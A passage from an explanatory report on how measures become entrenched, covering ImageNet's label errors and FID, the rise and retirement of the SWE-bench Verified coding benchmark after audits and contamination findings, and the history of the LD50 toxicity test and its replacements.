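|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

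The last row gives the score the original labels would get if they were a model's answers. Two models score higher, which means that when either model's answer differed from the ImageNet label, the raters chose the model's answer more often than the label.

Progress also looked smaller on the new labels. Each additional point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. NoisyStudent-L2's lead over BiT-L shrank from 0.83 points to 0.01.

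Part of the missing progress was improvement at predicting which of several correct labels the annotators had recorded. More than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time. It had learned a labeling habit of the people who built the dataset, which doesn't help it classify photographs from other sources.

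### Why a few per cent of errors matters

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag 5,440 pictures in the ImageNet validation set whose labels conflicted with a neural network's predictions. Five crowd workers reviewed each one. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the set, fewer than three of the five workers supported the original label. Experts then examined a sample that included pictures the program had not flagged and found faults in about 16% of the unflagged ones, which puts the total nearer 20% of the set. These counts include pictures with several correct labels or none.

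Removing the mislabelled pictures left the ranking of 34 models essentially unchanged. But on the 1,428 pictures where workers agreed on a different label, correcting the labels almost reversed the order. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes. The method may also have contributed to the reversal, because the program used ResNet-50's predictions to propose the corrections that workers confirmed, which would favour networks similar to ResNet-50.

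Such errors can decide a close contest, as an invented example shows. Suppose 47,000 of the 50,000 labels are right and 3,000 are wrong. Model A answers 91% of the correctly labelled pictures correctly and model B 92%, so B is better. On the mislabelled pictures, A reproduces the wrong label 40% of the time and B 20%. A's reported accuracy is then 87.9% and B's 87.7%, so the worse model ranks higher. If B had been five points better on the correctly labelled pictures, the errors would not have changed the ranking. The same 6% of bad labels therefore did little harm in 2012, when AlexNet won by a wide margin, but much more once leading models were less than a point apart.

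For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had trained annotators relabel the whole ImageNet validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images needed more than one label. The model DINOv3 scored higher than the model SigLIP2 on the original labels (86.5% to 85.8%) but lower on the new ones (87.7% to 88.4%).

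Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points from the correction, whereas general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained five or six, presumably because they had never learned the quirks of those labels. However, the annotators could see labels suggested by other models, including a close relative of SigLIP2, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the annotators' choices.

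### Do the gains carry over?

ImageNet accuracy matters because researchers use it to predict how well a network will do on other visual tasks, not because many people need photographs sorted into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this with 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. When the researchers kept the features each network had learned from ImageNet and trained only a new classifier on top, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99. When they retrained the whole network, it was 0.96.

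These figures are very high, but there were exceptions. Some training techniques that slightly raised ImageNet accuracy made the features much worse for other tasks. On two small datasets, each made up of very similar categories, training on ImageNet first hardly helped.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of these datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably bring better results. For some tasks, adding altered copies of the training pictures helped even though changing the network did not.

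The two results are compatible because the benchmarks that researchers scrape from the web to compare models tend to resemble ImageNet, while satellite images don't. ImageNet accuracy was a good proxy for performance on photographs like those in ImageNet, but developers working with other kinds of images had to test their models on those images.

### What held the score in place

As with BLEU, authors wanted a score that readers could compare with earlier ones, and most of those earlier scores were already available for ImageNet. Anyone could download trained networks and check their scores. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, took all 34 of their models from two public collections. Developers also used these networks as starting points for other vision systems, so a better ImageNet model had practical uses beyond the paper that reported it.

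Fixed training recipes made comparisons on ImageNet fairer, but they also made it harder to move to another dataset. Beyer and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 78.5% without changing the network, by training it for ten times as long, removing doubtful labels from the training data and changing the loss function. That gain is larger than the two-point gap between ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-152 under the ordinary recipe. An author who claims that a new design is better therefore has to train it in the same way, and on the same images, as the designs it competes with. Moving to another dataset would mean retraining all the competitors, which takes far more computation than scoring finished translations with a different metric.

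*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes the broader appeal of a shared benchmark. Once a rich institution has paid for the data, everyone else can compete. Researchers can judge a result by a single agreed number without waiting for slower methods such as peer review, and using a familiar dataset makes new work look legitimate.

Koch and colleagues used 26,691 papers on 133 tasks to measure how far research had concentrated on a few datasets. Their index, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if a task's papers use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If 100 papers used five datasets 58, 20, 10, 8 and 4 times, the coefficient would be 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Concentration makes a dataset harder to leave,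 but it isn't proof of lock-in, since people may gather around a dataset because it is good.

### The contest ends and the score survives

The organisers' workshop page, ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), announced that year's contest as the last and said the workshop would set aside time for unanswered questions. On the day of the workshop, ImageNet (2017) said it was "passing the baton to Kaggle", a website that hosts data science competitions. The classification pictures had not changed since 2012.

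Ending the ImageNet contest had little effect on the use of the score, because researchers were already measuring their own models' accuracy on the public validation set. The organisers also did not ask people to stop using the images. The publisher of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified later did ask this for its own test. The ImageNet website still directs visitors to Kaggle for the data. The end of the contest also removed the obvious place to introduce a better test, whereas machine translation still had its annual contests for this.

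### Why the corrected labels didn't take over

ReaL looked like an easy replacement because it was free, used the same images, and could be computed from a model's existing predictions. But Volkov and colleagues report that six years later, most researchers still use the 2012 labels.

One likely reason is that authors had little to gain from switching. Models ranked in broadly the same order on both sets of labels, so readers would learn little from the new number, and among strong models a one-point improvement on the old labels would be only half a point on the new ones. A careful author could report both numbers, but readers would still compare the old one.

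Another reason is that there was no single set of corrected labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), which came out within weeks of ReaL, had annotators choose among several labels for 10,000 of the validation pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists another project that covered 40% of the validation set. The projects disagreed even about what share of pictures need several labels. Earlier estimates ran from 11.0% to 21.6%, while Volkov and colleagues put it at 33.3%.

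Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because ImageNet's categories overlap and there is no clear size below which an object stops counting. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object, but gave this up because the answers depended on how far each person zoomed in. In a set of hard cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators changed their minds about half the time.

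New test sets that reuse ImageNet's categories also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that the set Recht's team built has at least 436 in 10,000. Harder test sets can have an even larger share, because a picture that every model gets "wrong" may simply be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models tend to fail on. In the sample that a person checked, about 41% of the labels were wrong, and between 42% and 48% of the errors made by the five best models fell on pictures flagged as mislabelled.

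By the three questions set out earlier, the original labels were locked in after 2020, but only mildly. The faults were known, a usable alternative existed, and the old score still influenced which networks people published and adopted. But the field lost little by keeping the original labels as long as the models being compared were several points apart. For closer comparisons, the better remedy was to treat a lead of less than a point as a tie, which was easy and needed no coordination.

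### CLIP changes the comparison

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online instead of from ImageNet's labels. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a strawberry" and picks the closest. It can do this for any list of categories without training on labelled examples of them, an ability called zero-shot classification. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reported results on more than 30 datasets. CLIP was also much more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

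This weakened the score as a measure more than the end of the contest or the corrections did. Most earlier networks had trained on the same 1.28 million images, so a higher score was usually evidence of a better network or training method. Some of the strongest, such as BiT-L, had already used additional images. CLIP did not train on that shared set, so its score depended heavily on the data OpenAI had collected. Two models with equal ImageNet accuracy could now differ greatly in what else they could do, and ImageNet became one test among dozens.

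People still expect to see ImageNet accuracy first. Volkov and colleagues say that ImageNet results appear in nearly every recent paper on a new vision architecture, and that top-1 accuracy remains the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. The metric makes much less sense for general-purpose AI models. When Volkov's team tested GPT-5.4 on the original labels, it scored 72.5%, below the 76.1% that Beyer's team recorded for ResNet-50, a network from 2015, but nobody would choose between the two for practical work on that basis.

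### FID, a second default

ImageNet also became the standard test for programs that generate pictures, a job its designers had not built it for. Here the usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which dates from 2017. It uses Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. It then compares the averages and the spread of these numbers for real and generated pictures:

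FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^(1/2)).

Here μᵣ and μ₉ are the averages for the real and generated pictures, Σᵣ and Σ₉ are matrices that describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. If each picture had only one number, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, averages of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give an FID of 1 + 1 = 2.

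The formula ignores everything else about the two groups. Suppose half the real pictures have the value 3 and half have 7, while the generated pictures' values follow a bell curve with the same mean of 5 and the same standard deviation of 2. FID is then zero, a perfect score, even though the values in the two groups are distributed very differently. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out more generally that real features often don't follow a bell curve. It also objects to the choice of network, because a good classifier learns to ignore blur and odd textures that people notice at once. A blurred strawberry, for example, is still a strawberry. Versions of FID that use CLIP or DINO instead of Inception have the same weakness.

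The errors are large enough to mislead developers. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, cite an experiment in which tuning a generator for the lowest FID gave the worst individual pictures, as scored by a model of human preferences. They found that when the real pictures used for comparison are very varied, FID can get worse as the generated pictures improve. *FeaTok* (2026) reports that ImageNet's validation pictures score 1.68 against the training set. Some generators now score lower, so by FID their pictures are closer to the training set than the real validation pictures are, although they are still easy to tell from real photographs.

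Researchers keep using FID anyway. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls it the most popular metric of its kind and says people often use it without properly assessing its limits. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) discusses FID for small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing but warns that a network trained on large colour photographs may suit them poorly.

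Specialists show signs of moving away from FID. *FeaTok* bases its main results on a newer measure that uses several networks, and reports FID in an appendix. By convention, its generator still runs with different settings for FID than for the newer measure.

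## SWE-bench Verified in AI coding

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks that AI companies used to show how well their models write code. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and advised everyone to stop using it in February 2026, saying that many of the tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers during training. The benchmark was therefore the default for at most eighteen months, compared with about twenty years for BLEU.

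### How the score works

Jimenez and colleagues built the original benchmark, SWE-bench, in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature. A programmer had already fixed the issue and supplied tests to check the fix. The AI model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

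A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed on the old code and should pass if the model has fixed the issue. The second group passed on the old code and is run again to check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a change that passes 41 of 42 tests gets no credit. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

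Each set of tests was written to check one programmer's fix, so a different correct fix may fail. In one task, the model had to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The original programmer had added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests require a function with that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that gives the function another name will fail even if its fix works.

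OpenAI had a safety reason to care about such faults. It uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. At the time, a model's skill at software engineering counted towards its rating for acting autonomously, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), so unfair tests could make a model look less capable than it was. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500. Companies soon routinely quoted the score on these 500 tasks when they announced new models.

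### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It published its findings on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and announced that it had stopped reporting the score.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular fix, as with `get_annotation`. In 26, the tests checked for things the task description left out. For example, one programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. The other seven had miscellaneous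 faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%, less than three points above the best score in February.

Models have since gone well past that ceiling. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 95.0% in a table compiled in June from the companies' own documents. Fable 5 failed only about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Either it was very good at guessing what the tests required or it had been exposed to the answers.

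### Answers in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has trained on its tasks or answers. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because AI companies train their models on public code, and the benchmark's tasks and fixes come from popular public projects.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the option anyway, along with the approximate software version that introduced it.

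OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to get the other model to produce them. In the worst cases, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini reproduced the description and the fix for one task after seeing only its identification number.

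This is convincing evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI also reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. We can't work out from this evidence how much their scores rose, because OpenAI published examples but no count.

Contamination also tends to get worse with time, unlike the faults of the earlier measures, such as ImageNet's wrong labels. The longer a benchmark is popular, the more copies and discussions of its answers appear online, where later models can train on them. Contamination can therefore cause the kind of fall in validity that, in the earlier worked example, ended lock-in without coordination.

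### The successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks from the data company Scale AI. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task asked the model to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one, so they never checked the new feature. Another task's tests came from a version of the project that still had a bug, so correct code would fail them.

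Companies used Pro anyway, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026, four and a half months after the recommendation.

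OpenAI also had a commercial motive for criticizing Pro. In June its GPT-5.5 had a score of 58.6% on the benchmark, compared with 80.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. However, the criticism doesn't depend on OpenAI's claims. The LessWrong post was months older, and a commenter there who had audited all of Pro estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable.

### What companies report now

The AI company xAI reported no results on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro when it released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists six coding benchmarks, each with results from an outside firm. The card's biology section still includes WMDP. Opus 5 and Fable 5 in the table are Anthropic models.

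| Benchmark | Task | Firm that ran it | Grok 4.6 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Editing several files in a code editor | Cursor | 70.8% | Grok 4.6 |
| APEX-SWE | Connecting systems and diagnosing faults | Mercor | 56.4% | Opus 5, 63.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Changes that a project's maintainers would accept | Cognition | 61.3% | Fable 5, 64.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long programming tasks | Datacurve | 67.0% | Opus 5, 74.0% |
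| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Projects that can take a model hours | Abundant AI | 31.9% | Opus 5, 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Hard jobs on the command line | Harbor | 26.0% | Opus 5, 43.5% |

OpenAI made similar choices. In September, it launched GPT-6 Astra with scores on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, an internal test and an outside firm's index, but not on SWE-bench, as the coding table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows. In November, it promoted the cheaper of its two new GPT-6.2 models with a result on FrontierCode 2.0, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

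OpenAI and xAI no longer use Verified scores to market their models, but not everyone dropped the benchmark at once. Anthropic was still publishing Verified scores in June, alongside its Pro scores. The academics who maintain SWE-bench kept Verified as the default view on their website. The research group Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but has labelled it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

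### Why the switch was quick

OpenAI was both a steward of the benchmark and one of its most prominent users. When it stopped reporting its score, its rivals lost one of the main comparisons that made their own scores worth reporting. R&D World's table, for example, has no Verified score for GPT-5.5. WMT could tell researchers to stop using BLEU, but its own withdrawal could not make the metric less useful to them.

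The number of users mattered too. In the earlier worked example, a new measure takes over once slightly more than a quarter of users switch together. A quarter would have meant hundreds of research groups for BLEU, but it means only two or three companies among the leading AI developers. These companies also have no peer reviewers to complain about a missing score.

Saturation gave AI companies a marketing reason to move away from SWE-bench Verified, because a company advertising a better model wants a test on which the improvement looks large. Between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and its stronger Fable 5, the Verified score rose by 6.4 points, from 88.6% to 95.0%, while the SWE-bench Pro score rose by 10.8 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, compared with 37.3% for OpenAI's previous best model.

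Other benchmarks were also available. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists Pro scores for models that six companies released before OpenAI's announcement, though some of the scores may have been added later, and OpenAI had been reporting Pro scores for months. Switching took little work, because anyone with access to a finished AI model can run it on new coding tasks without the retraining that a new image dataset requires. Firms such as Cognition and Datacurve now do this for many companies' models, so a company that adopts one of their benchmarks gets its competitors' scores too.

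It is hard to say how much the audit contributed to companies dropping Verified. According to the LessWrong post, other people had documented its broken tasks before OpenAI did, and companies had kept using it. They stopped when the scores were also bunching near the top. ImageNet's corrected labels were backed by equally good evidence but made the differences between strong models look smaller, and they were never widely adopted.

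### Did one default just replace another?

OpenAI replaced Verified with a benchmark built in nearly the same way, from old code changes and the tests that came with them, and the new benchmark turned out to have the same kinds of fault. A sceptic could therefore say that the field was locked into this method of building benchmarks, that Verified was only one product of it, and that the method was never really displaced. The method is attractive because each old code change supplies a task, an answer and a scoring program with almost no extra work.

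That description is fair for February to July 2026 but fits the months since less well, because no single score has replaced Verified and some of the new benchmarks work differently. FrontierCode, for example, adds criteria written by the projects' maintainers, who also care about the style of a change and whether it does more than they asked. This addresses the complaint that passing tests is a poor proxy for useful code, though it takes more expert time.

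The history also makes Verified a weak example of lock-in, because it is doubtful that a better measure was available before 2026. About 30% of the tasks in the best-known alternative were broken. Verified does resemble a case of lock-in in that its faults were known and it influenced both OpenAI's safety assessments and how companies presented their models.

A company can now choose from so many benchmarks that it can pick those on which its model scores well. Grok 4.6 came first on only one of the six that xAI chose, CursorBench. The firm behind that benchmark had helped xAI develop the model and supplied training data from its users' work.

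DeepSWE's limits are already visible. In OpenAI's September table, four models from three companies scored between 72.7% and 74.1%. The benchmark has 113 tasks, according to the software company Vellum, so each task is worth nearly 0.9 points and the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is less than two tasks. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra 1.4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) put it four points behind.

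Frequent replacement also makes progress difficult to follow. Terminal-Bench went through versions 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0 between June and September 2026. Fable 5's published scores were 84.3% on version 2.1, 34.1% on 3.0 and 44.5% on 4.0.

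## The LD50 test in chemical regulation

The LD50 (short for "lethal dose, 50%") is the single dose of a substance that would kill half of a large group of animals. Toxicologists usually give it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a lower figure means a stronger poison. From 1981 the standard method for measuring it was Test Guideline 401 of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD deleted Guideline 401 in 2002, about two decades after toxicologists published the main objections to it, but regulators still sort chemicals into hazard classes by their LD50.

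### A measure for impure drugs

In the 1920s several important medicines, such as insulin and the heart drug digitalis, were not available in chemically pure form, so drug makers had to check the strength of a batch by its effects on animals. For poisonous substances they commonly stated a "minimal lethal dose". The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan complained that this term could mean the dose that killed an occasional animal, half of them or all of them. For dysentery toxin in mice, the last was about 20 times the first. *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (Trevan, 1927) proposed replacing the term with the dose that kills 50% of the animals, which it abbreviated to LD50.

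His main example was cocaine, which he injected into the veins of some 300 mice. He drew a smooth curve through the results, which gives these death rates:

| Dose for a 20-gram mouse | Mice killed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mg | 1% |
| 0.4 mg | 16% |
| 0.5 mg | 54% |
| 0.6 mg | 79% |
| 0.7 mg | 90% |
| 0.8 mg | 96.5% |

The death rate rises from 16% at 0.4 mg to 54% at 0.5 mg, so the LD50 must lie between those doses. Linear interpolation gives 0.4 + 0.1 × 34/38 = 0.49 mg, or about 24 mg per kilogram of mouse.

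Trevan had practical reasons for choosing the middle of the curve. If every animal in a group dies, the experimenter learns only that the dose was enough to kill them all, and it may have been far more than enough. Near the middle, a small change in the dose visibly changes the number of deaths. The experimenter can also find the midpoint without mapping the whole curve.

Trevan acknowledged the test's errors. If a laboratory gave exactly the LD50 to many groups of 30 mice, the number of deaths per group would range from about 7 to 23. With only five mice at each dose, the laboratory might not distinguish 0.38 mg of cocaine from 0.7 mg. The animals' sensitivity also changed over time. Guinea pigs tolerated different amounts of diphtheria toxin in summer and winter, and on one occasion his mice needed 54% more insulin than usual before half of them had convulsions.

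His remedy was to test each new batch alongside a standard preparation of the same drug, on animals from the same stock. If the mice were unusually hardy, both results would shift together and their ratio would still be right. Regulators later adopted the LD50 for pesticides and industrial chemicals without this safeguard, and treated the number as a property of the chemical.

### What the number leaves out

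Two substances can have the same LD50 and still be very different poisons. In this invented example, both have an LD50 of 100 mg/kg, but the animals vary much more in their sensitivity to B than to A:

| Dose | Killed by A | Killed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg/kg | 0% | 2% |
| 30 mg/kg | 0% | 15% |
| 50 mg/kg | 0.1% | 27% |
| 100 mg/kg | 50% | 50% |
| 200 mg/kg | 99.9% | 73% |

B is much more dangerous to anyone who swallows a small amount. Toxicologists describe this difference with the slope of the dose-response curve, which is 10 for A and 2 for B in their usual units.

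The LD50 also omits how the animals died, how long they took to die and whether the survivors recovered. Laboratories following Guideline 401 collected some of this information by watching the animals for at least 14 days, recording symptoms such as tremors and convulsions, and dissecting every animal. But a chemical's legal class depended only on the LD50.

### How it became a legal requirement

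By 1981, practically all government guidelines for testing chemicals included the LD50 test, according to *Significance of the LD50-test for the toxicological evaluation of chemical substances* (Zbinden and Flury-Roversi, 1981). The OECD included it in its first set of test guidelines in May of that year. A European Community directive that took effect in September used it to define three classes: "very toxic" for an LD50 below 25 mg/kg, "toxic" below 200 and "harmful" below 2,000.

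Guideline 401 normally called for at least three doses, each given to five male and five female rats, so a full test took at least 30 animals. If a dose of 5,000 mg/kg killed none of the rats given it, the laboratory could stop testing.

The guideline came with a binding agreement called mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by an OECD guideline and meets the OECD's quality rules, regulators in the other member countries have to accept the results. According to the OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines* (2001), this saves companies and governments from paying for the same test twice and prevents countries from using testing rules to keep out foreign products. The agreement covered only tests that followed OECD guidelines, which made it important for a test method to be included in them.

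### The case against a precise figure

Zbinden and Flury-Roversi argued that the LD50 is not a biological constant, because it varies with the animals' strain, age, sex and diet, and with the temperature, season and cages. Standardising these conditions reduces the variation but can't remove it. Zbinden elsewhere called the standard test little more than "a ritual mass execution of animals". He and Flury-Roversi recommended simpler tests on fewer animals, which were precise enough for most purposes, along with closer study of which organs the chemical had damaged. Toxicologists had already made this change for dogs and monkeys.

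The European Commission had begun to measure the variation in 1977. *Intercomparison study on the determination of single administration toxicity in rats* (1979) reports that the Commission asked 65 laboratories in eight countries to find the LD50 of the same five chemicals in rats. The results varied widely, possibly because the laboratories had used different procedures. In a second round, 100 laboratories followed a common procedure, and the early results suggested much closer agreement. The findings supported a standard guideline as much as they counted against the test.

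Even so, results still varied considerably after standardisation. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) collected results for 2,441 chemicals with more than one entry in the databases in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*. On average, a repeat study put a chemical in the same hazard class only about 60% of the time. They estimated a margin of error of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so a measured LD50 of 300 mg/kg is compatible with values from roughly 170 to 520 mg/kg.

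The 60% figure may be too pessimistic. When databases listed the same value twice for a chemical, Karmaus and colleagues usually kept only one, because they couldn't tell a repeat test from a copied record. This would have removed some of the cases in which two laboratories agreed exactly.

A few deaths could decide a chemical's class. Suppose a laboratory gives three groups of ten rats doses of 100, 200 and 400 mg/kg, and 1, 4 and 9 rats die, respectively. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives an LD50 of 230 mg/kg, so the 1981 European rules would have classed the chemical as "harmful". If two more rats had died at the middle dose, the LD50 would have been 174 mg/kg and the class would have been "toxic".

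The other objection was that a precise LD50 for rats is a poor guide to the lethal dose in humans. For 39 chemicals with known lethal doses in humans, predictions from rat LD50s were typically off by a factor of about four. The OECD's experts had conceded much of this at the start in Guideline 401, which described the LD50 as a relatively coarse measurement and warned that extrapolating it to humans was valid only to a very limited degree.

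In the early 1980s, the Danish toxicologists Carstensen, Knudsen and Meyer quoted those warnings in *The regulatory use of the LD50 test*. They thought Guideline 401 was technically excellent but far too thorough for its purpose. A regulator rarely needs to test 30 rats just to learn whether the LD50 is above or below 200 mg/kg. They suggested giving a low dose to a few animals, waiting some hours, doubling the dose for the next few, and stopping when animals began to die. The OECD adopted a similar method two decades later.

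### Why regulators kept it

In 1981, a member of Parliament asked the British government to ban the LD50 test for medicines. The minister Geoffrey Finsberg defended the test, calling its results "invaluable" for assessing the safety of medicines (Hansard, 1981). He cited a 1979 report by an official advisory committee that had recommended letting the tests continue. He also said that a ban would conflict with European directives on medicines, which called for an LD50 where possible, and that drug regulators required the results. These last two arguments relied on existing requirements and would have applied whether or not the test was useful.

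Regulators of pesticides and consumer products had more specific reasons, which the OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) lists. Some wanted a single estimate of the LD50, with a margin of error, to assess risks to people and wildlife. At least one country wanted products used by the general public tested at doses as high as 5,000 mg/kg, to confirm that they were nearly harmless.

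Mixtures gave regulators another reason, and here the LD50 test could actually save animals. Instead of testing every brand of weedkiller, a regulator can estimate a product's LD50 from those of its ingredients. For two ingredients that make up *C*₁ and *C*₂ per cent of the product, the usual formula is

100 / LD50(mixture) = *C*₁ / LD50₁ + *C*₂ / LD50₂.

If 10% of a product has an LD50 of 100 mg/kg and the other 90% has an LD50 of 5,000, the mixture's LD50 is about 850. The formula for this calculation needs a single LD50 for each ingredient. Some tests give only a range, but that is often enough to classify the mixture. If the regulator knew only that the first ingredient's LD50 was between 50 and 300, the mixture's would be between about 460 and 1,950, and either end of that range would be "harmful" under the 1981 European rules. An OECD expert group eventually agreed that regulators could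 classify mixtures from ranges as well as from single estimates.

The OECD did respond to the complaints about animals. In 1987 it revised Guideline 401 and cut the minimum from 30 animals to 20.

### Three replacements

Toxicologists developed three tests that use fewer animals. In each, the laboratory doses a few animals, normally females, and uses the result to choose the next dose.

The British Toxicology Society proposed the **fixed dose procedure** in 1984, and the OECD adopted it as Guideline 420 in 1992. The laboratory uses only four doses: 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg. It looks for the dose that makes animals so clearly ill that the next dose up would probably kill them. For example, if one rat becomes ill but survives at 300 mg/kg, the laboratory gives four more rats the same dose. If they also become ill and no more than one of the five dies, it concludes that the LD50 is between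 300 and 2,000 mg/kg.

In the **acute toxic class method**, Guideline 423, the laboratory uses the same four doses, but it tests rats in groups of three and counts deaths. If all three rats survive 300 mg/kg, three more get the same dose as a check. If at most one of those dies, the next three get 2,000 mg/kg. If two or three of that last group die, the LD50 is again between 300 and 2,000 mg/kg. The OECD adopted this method in 1996 as "the second alternative" to the conventional test, according to the introduction to its guideline, *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001).

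The **up-and-down procedure**, Guideline 425, is the only one that gives a single estimate of the LD50. The laboratory doses one rat at a time, usually 48 hours apart. It multiplies the next dose by about 3.2 if the rat survives and divides it by 3.2 if the rat dies. Without other information, the first dose is 175 mg/kg. If rats survive 175 and 560 but one dies at about 1,800, the laboratory goes back to 560. If rats then keep surviving 560 and dying at 1,800, the estimate settles near 1,000. The statistical idea dates from the 1940s, and Robert Bruce proposed it for testing chemicals in 1985.

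| | Fixed dose | Acute toxic class | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guideline | 420 | 423 | 425 |
| First adopted | 1992 | 1996 | 1998 |
| Animals per step | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| What decides the next step | Clear signs of poisoning | Deaths | Deaths |
| Animals in a typical test | 5–7 | 7 | 6–9 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Result | Range | Range | Estimate with margin of error |

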